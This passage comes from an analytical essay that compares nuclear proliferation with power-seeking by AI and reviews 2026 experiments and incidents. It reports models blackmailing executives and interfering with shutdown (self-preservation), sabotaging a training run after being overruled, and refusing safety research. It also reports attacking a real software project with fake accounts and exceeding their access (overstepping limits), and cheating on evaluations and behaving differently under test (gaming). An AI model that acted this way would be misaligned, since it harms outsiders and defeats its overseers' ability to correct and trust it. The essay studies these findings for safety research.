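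Copying also makes the numbers less reassuring because copies of one model would tend to share the same faults. The world has survived a few unusually reckless governments partly because their neighbours were different. Copies could also survive an attack that would end a state's nuclear programme, since destroying one leaves the others. But copying also helps defenders, because large numbers of fast AI systems could watch for trouble.

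A nuclear weapons programme takes years, which gives other governments time to notice it, argue and respond. They can photograph an enrichment plant and bomb it. An AI system might take the equivalent step in hours by copying itself to a machine its owners don't control. But in some ways an AI system is easier to monitor than a state. Iraq hid a project that employed thousands of people. An AI developer can record everything a system writes on the company's own computers and test the same system repeatedly, which nobody can do with a government's cabinet. These advantages last only while the system stays on machines the developer controls and doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test.

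These differences mostly weaken the constraints that held threatened states back. They don't show that AI systems will want power more than states do.

### Three hypotheses about agents and power

The nuclear record could reflect any of three tendencies. Agents might seek power regardless of the harm to themselves, seek it when it benefits them on balance, or mostly not want it beyond what they need for ordinary purposes.

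| Hypothesis | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seek power regardless | The Soviet Union and Pakistan built the bomb despite the danger | South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure, and the United States did not use its monopoly to attack |
| Agents seek power when it pays | Interest in a bomb returned when protection weakened in South Korea and West Germany | France built the bomb while similarly placed neighbours did not, and party quarrels delayed Sweden's choice |
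| Agents mostly do not want power | Most states never started a programme | Many of the most capable states did explore one |

The first hypothesis fits the evidence poorly. Of the ten countries that could have built a bomb in the early 1960s and were free to do so, three did. If each had a nine in ten chance of doing so, the chance of three or fewer building one would be below one in 100,000. That calculation treats the decisions as independent, which they weren't, but no reasonable correction would make the hypothesis plausible, because several of the seven that abstained had begun work and then stopped when a bomb became less attractive. Few careful writers hold this view. Bostrom's thesis allows for drawbacks, and drawbacks make up most of Carlsmith's framework.

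The other two hypotheses are much harder to tell apart. At a one in four risk of attack, the state in the earlier decision tree abstains although it would like a bomb, and a state that finds nuclear weapons shameful also abstains. They behave differently only when the risk falls below one in five. Testing the hypotheses therefore requires states for which the bomb became safe and useful while little else changed.

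South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany come closest to distinguishing the two hypotheses, because the protection they counted on varied, and they favour the second. But they are well known because their governments showed an interest in the bomb, so we can't infer from them what is typical. The restraint of Canada and Japan fits either hypothesis, since both had American protection. Hymans thinks the bomb is useless for almost all military purposes and so appeals mainly to leaders who are "paranoid and power-mad". If he is right, a state with an ordinary appetite for power would abstain, so its abstention would not show whether it wanted power.

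Seven of the ten able countries tried to get the bomb by Levite's broad definition, but only four did by Jo and Gartzke's stricter one: China, France, India and Sweden. The higher count is hard to reconcile with a general indifference to power. The second hypothesis therefore has somewhat better support, but it is also easier to fit to any case, because one can nearly always find some disadvantage that explains why a particular state held back.

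## What AI systems have done when power would help them

Researchers can put the same language model in the same situation hundreds of times, change one thing, and see whether its behaviour changes, which nobody can do with a government. Most of these tests involve agents, which are language models that can use software tools and work through a long task on their own. An agent might gain power by getting money, computing capacity or access to other systems, influencing people, or preventing its own replacement. The factors that matter for states have rough counterparts for AI systems: a threat to the system, a conflict between its goals and those of the people it works for, an opportunity to act, and the response it should expect.

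### Threats and conflicting goals

In its 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could carry on with its work or threaten to reveal the affair. The researchers separately varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal they had given it.

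When Claude Opus 4 faced both replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's, its rate of blackmail and similar misconduct reached 96 per cent, The Jerusalem Post reports. Either pressure alone was enough for some models. Many resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement by a system that shared their goal. In a second scenario, some leaked confidential documents when their goal conflicted with the company's but nobody planned to replace them. With neither pressure, the models almost never resorted to blackmail or leaked documents.

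This looks like Thayer's claim that a threat is sufficient for a state to build the bomb. The usual objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The emails gave the model a secret to exploit, a deadline, and hardly any other way to object. The models may also have suspected that the scenarios were contrived. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably a test. So the model was not simply performing for the testers, but we can infer little from the 96 per cent rate about how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

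Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that its newer models no longer do it. If so, the models were imitating a familiar character, much as Amodei describes, and may not have been working out what would serve their goals. Such imitation can still do harm, but better training data might remove the tendency even though power would remain just as useful.

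In experiments, instructions can greatly change how often models interfere with being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research had models solve a series of maths problems, then warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment with instructions saying that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the interference disappeared. Much of the interference therefore seems to have come from models treating the problems as a task they had to finish.

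### Which pressures make a difference

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tried to separate the causes more systematically. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) aimed to start turning Bostrom's thesis into an empirical theory. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the model. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

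Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that an agent calculating how to reach its goals should care about them: whether it had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's, whether it faced a threat, whether anyone would review its actions, whether misbehaving would achieve anything, and whether its reasoning was private. The other six included instructions about how to behave, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. The statistical model was:

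P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)))

P is the probability that the AI model misbehaves, b sets the base rate for each AI model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one factor. In this formula, each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed amount. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 33 per cent to 50 per cent, but raises 1 per cent only to about 2 per cent.

The strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what all twelve factors could explain. Having a goal and having one that conflicted with people's goals were among the strongest factors. In 92 per cent of the cases where either had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour. Threats had less consistent effects, and the effects of possible human review were less consistent still. Instructions not to misbehave and instructions about whether to act independently also made a large difference.

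The result that fits instrumental convergence worst is that models misbehaved at nearly the same rate whether or not misbehaving would achieve anything. An agent that hides a message to avoid being replaced should hide it only if that would prevent the replacement. A state that started a bomb programme just as readily without uranium as with it would not seem to be weighing means and ends. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the models may have missed whether misbehaving would work, because their scenarios discussed conflicts at length but hinted at efficacy more subtly.

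More capable models responded more strongly to a conflict of goals, though not always for a worrying reason. In one workplace scenario, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. When there was a goal conflict, recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, and this counted as misbehaviour.

The first versions of the workplaces typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers revised them until models misbehaved. That creates a risk of circular reasoning. If researchers adjust a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall whatever the threat's real effect, because they made the adjustments with the threat present. AISI reduced the problem by trying each revision on random combinations of factors and random models. The estimated effects of the factors are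 therefore better evidence than the absolute rates of misbehaviour, but they all come from scenarios designed to produce misbehaviour.

### Sabotage and refusal

Models can also act against the people they work for because they object to the work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve newer models in a simulated AI company as research assistants. The assistant had objected to a training run because the run would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project's leader had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials and hid this from the team in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 trials.

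Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the run without permission in 13 of 20 trials, but told the team. Opus 4.8 did so in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2. These models took a decision away from people who were entitled to make it, which is a small form of power. But none of them gained anything lasting for themselves. Open defiance also lets people respond, just as other states can respond to an open nuclear programme.

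These rates aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers were searching for failures and developed this scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 trials that it might be in a test. A separate AISI study, Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage when four leading models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, though two Claude models frequently refused to take part in safety research. A model that can refuse has a legitimate alternative to sabotage, and so less reason to interfere.

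### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026 AI agents took action against real people while UK AISI was testing how well models could hack. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says such tests deliberately gave models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, reports unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these cases in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

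In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

The models had plenty of opportunity to misbehave. Cyber Daily reports that a mistake in the set-up had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also said it had not been clear beforehand that models with alignment training needed to be told not to manipulate people.

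In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the case in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued to attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section saying not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

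This gap between words and behaviour is larger than the one Zhou and Ackerman found, where models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly. A model's answers about its values may therefore be poor evidence of what it will do during a difficult task. AISI suspects motivated reasoning, because Mythos 5's bad arguments always favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue.

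To test whether the incident was a fluke, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of runs, and the main reason it gave when it stopped short.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
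| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate for different reasons. GPT-5.5 resembles a state that fears an air strike, while Opus 5.5 resembles one that finds the bomb repugnant. If the barriers fell, or a similar model became better at getting past them, one would expect GPT-5.5's rate to rise but not Opus 5.5's. This inference relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not describe what causes their behavior, and Järviniemi and colleagues call the reasons only indicative.

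The newer Claude models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models' lower rates may show better values or a better ability to recognise tests. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is hard to interpret for a related reason, since it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. But it had also been told not to attack outside software (Markovic 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*), so it broke its instructions even if it thought that nobody would be hurt.

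### Power or persistence

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident in October 2026. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on one page the model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms. In other cases, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

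The false tip gained the model no power. It is better evidence of a system that carries out what it interprets as its task without considering the consequences. Access to paid data and to other people's servers is a form of power, but the models seem to have sought it to complete the task at hand.

Four earlier incidents support the same reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake had connected the models to it. The models worked alone, and according to Anthropic, they pursued only the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and did not hide what they had done.

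Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of these incidents, or one in 47,000. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. These rates are only roughly comparable because the first search missed some transcripts and the tests involved different models. AISI's tasks also had no apparent solution, which gave Mythos 5 more reason to look for one outside the test.

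Persistence at a task is relevant to instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because that would stop it from playing chess. Similarly, Mythos 5 sought accounts, access and influence over a stranger because they might help it find a piece of data. The incident supports the usefulness claim and, on a small scale, the pursuit claim, because a harmless goal was enough to make an agent seek control that nobody had given it.

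Bostrom's thesis goes further. An agent that valued resources and power for goals it might have later would have reason to collect more than its current task needed and to keep them afterward. None of the July accounts describes an agent doing this. One could test for it by letting an agent finish its task and then checking whether it gives up the access it gained. The incidents provide no direct evidence for the catastrophic pursuit claim, because the models' aims were narrow and a few fake accounts are far from enough to disempower humanity.

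### Capability and what training rewards

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

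If METR is right, today's safety is more like Iraq's failure to build a bomb than Sweden's decision to stop pursuing one. AISI's results partly support this, since practical barriers were the main thing that stopped Mythos 5. But Opus 5 attacked less often than the older Opus 4.8, so misbehaviour does not have to rise with each new model.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. If training favours whatever raises a score, and control over the people or computers that award the score would raise it, then training may favour seeking that control. This argument doesn't assume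 that an AI's goals are drawn at random.

There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports a July 2026 finding that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The step from cheating on a test to taking over is much larger. A model may learn particular tricks without caring about scores in general, as Turner argued about reward, and a takeover requires coherent plans that run far longer than any test. Christiano's estimate of three years is an expert's judgement about how quickly that could change, and none of these experiments can confirm or refute it.

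### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games against one another, each in charge of a nuclear-armed state. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing. Threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance.

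These results are alarming if anyone plans to let such models advise on nuclear strategy, but they have little bearing on nuclear restraint. The simulated states already had nuclear weapons, so the games tested whether a model would use them, not whether it would build them. Real nuclear states have fought wars without using theirs. The models also knew they were playing a game, and a player trying to win has less to fear from a nuclear exchange than a government does. A closer test would begin years earlier, with a state that has no nuclear weapons and could start a secret programme, seek an ally or do nothing.

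### Where AI systems behave like states

AI systems resemble states most clearly in how they respond to conflict. Conflicting goals make models more likely to misbehave, as a hostile neighbour makes a state more likely to start a nuclear programme. Threats have a similar but less reliable effect on models, and statistical studies of what drives proliferation leave the size of the effect uncertain for states as well. Practical barriers hold back some models that have no evident objection to attacking, much as fear of a strike has held back some governments.

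The expected response of others seems to affect models much less than states. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their nuclear weapons programs when their ally found out and threatened to leave, but in AISI's workplaces, the prospect of human review had only a small and inconsistent effect. One possible reason is that a language model has little to lose. If caught, it may forfeit the task, but it has no army, economy or alliance that others can threaten. Carlsmith compares an agent's best plan for gaining power with its best alternative. This assumes that the agent weighs failure, and it is not clear that these models do so consistently.

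Instructions affect the behaviour of models more than that of states. A sentence in o3's instructions was enough to stop most of its interference with shutdown, whereas no government has ended a weapons programme merely because it was instructed to. Developers therefore have a means of control with no real counterpart in nuclear policy, but it is unreliable. Mythos 5 attacked despite a note telling it not to.

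### An experiment to test the parallel

Existing studies cover parts of the comparison, but a direct test would vary threat, opportunity, detection and lawful alternatives independently. Suppose a model manages a long project in a sealed simulation, and at some point it could take control of computers that belong to another team. The researchers would set four conditions:

- Threat: the company either plans to cancel the project or has guaranteed its future.
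- Opportunity: an attempt to take the computers has either a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of working.
- Detection: either nobody checks, or a reviewer will probably notice, return the computers and set the project back.
- Lawful alternative: a formal request for more computing capacity will either probably succeed or certainly fail.

Two settings for each condition make 16 combinations. With 200 runs of each, a model would face the choice 3,200 times, and researchers could estimate each condition's effect by comparing 1,600 runs with the other 1,600. That is enough to distinguish a 5 per cent rate from a 10 per cent rate with little doubt. Researchers who study states have far fewer cases and cannot choose which states face a threat or have an ally.

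The three hypotheses about agents and power predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Attempts when taking power is easy, unobserved and the only way | Attempts when it is risky, observed or unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seek power regardless | Many | Many |
| Agents seek power when it pays | Many | Few |
| Agents mostly do not want power | Few | Few |

Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts more specifically that a threat should matter much more when there is also an opportunity. For example, a threat might raise the rate of attempts from 1 per cent to 30 per cent when success is likely, and have no effect when it isn't. The formula that Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues used would miss this, because it gives each factor the same effect on the odds whatever the others are. To detect it, the analysis would need extra terms for combinations of conditions. Solingen and Malnight made the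 same criticism of statistical work on states.

The scenario would have to state plainly how likely misbehaving is to work, since AISI's models may not have noticed whether it would. The researchers should ask the model afterwards what it had believed, and they should fix the scenarios in advance instead of adjusting them until something goes wrong. In half of the runs, the project could already have all the computing capacity it needs. A model that takes the computers anyway would be seeking power beyond its task, which none of the incidents of 2026 clearly shows.

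The hardest problem is that a model may recognise the experiment. A low rate in every combination could mean that it isn't disposed to seek power, or that it behaves well whenever it recognises signs of a test. Researchers could compare runs in which its output mentions a possible test with the other runs, but a model may recognise those signs without mentioning them. They could also hide the choice among thousands of ordinary tasks, but this would produce fewer useful runs.
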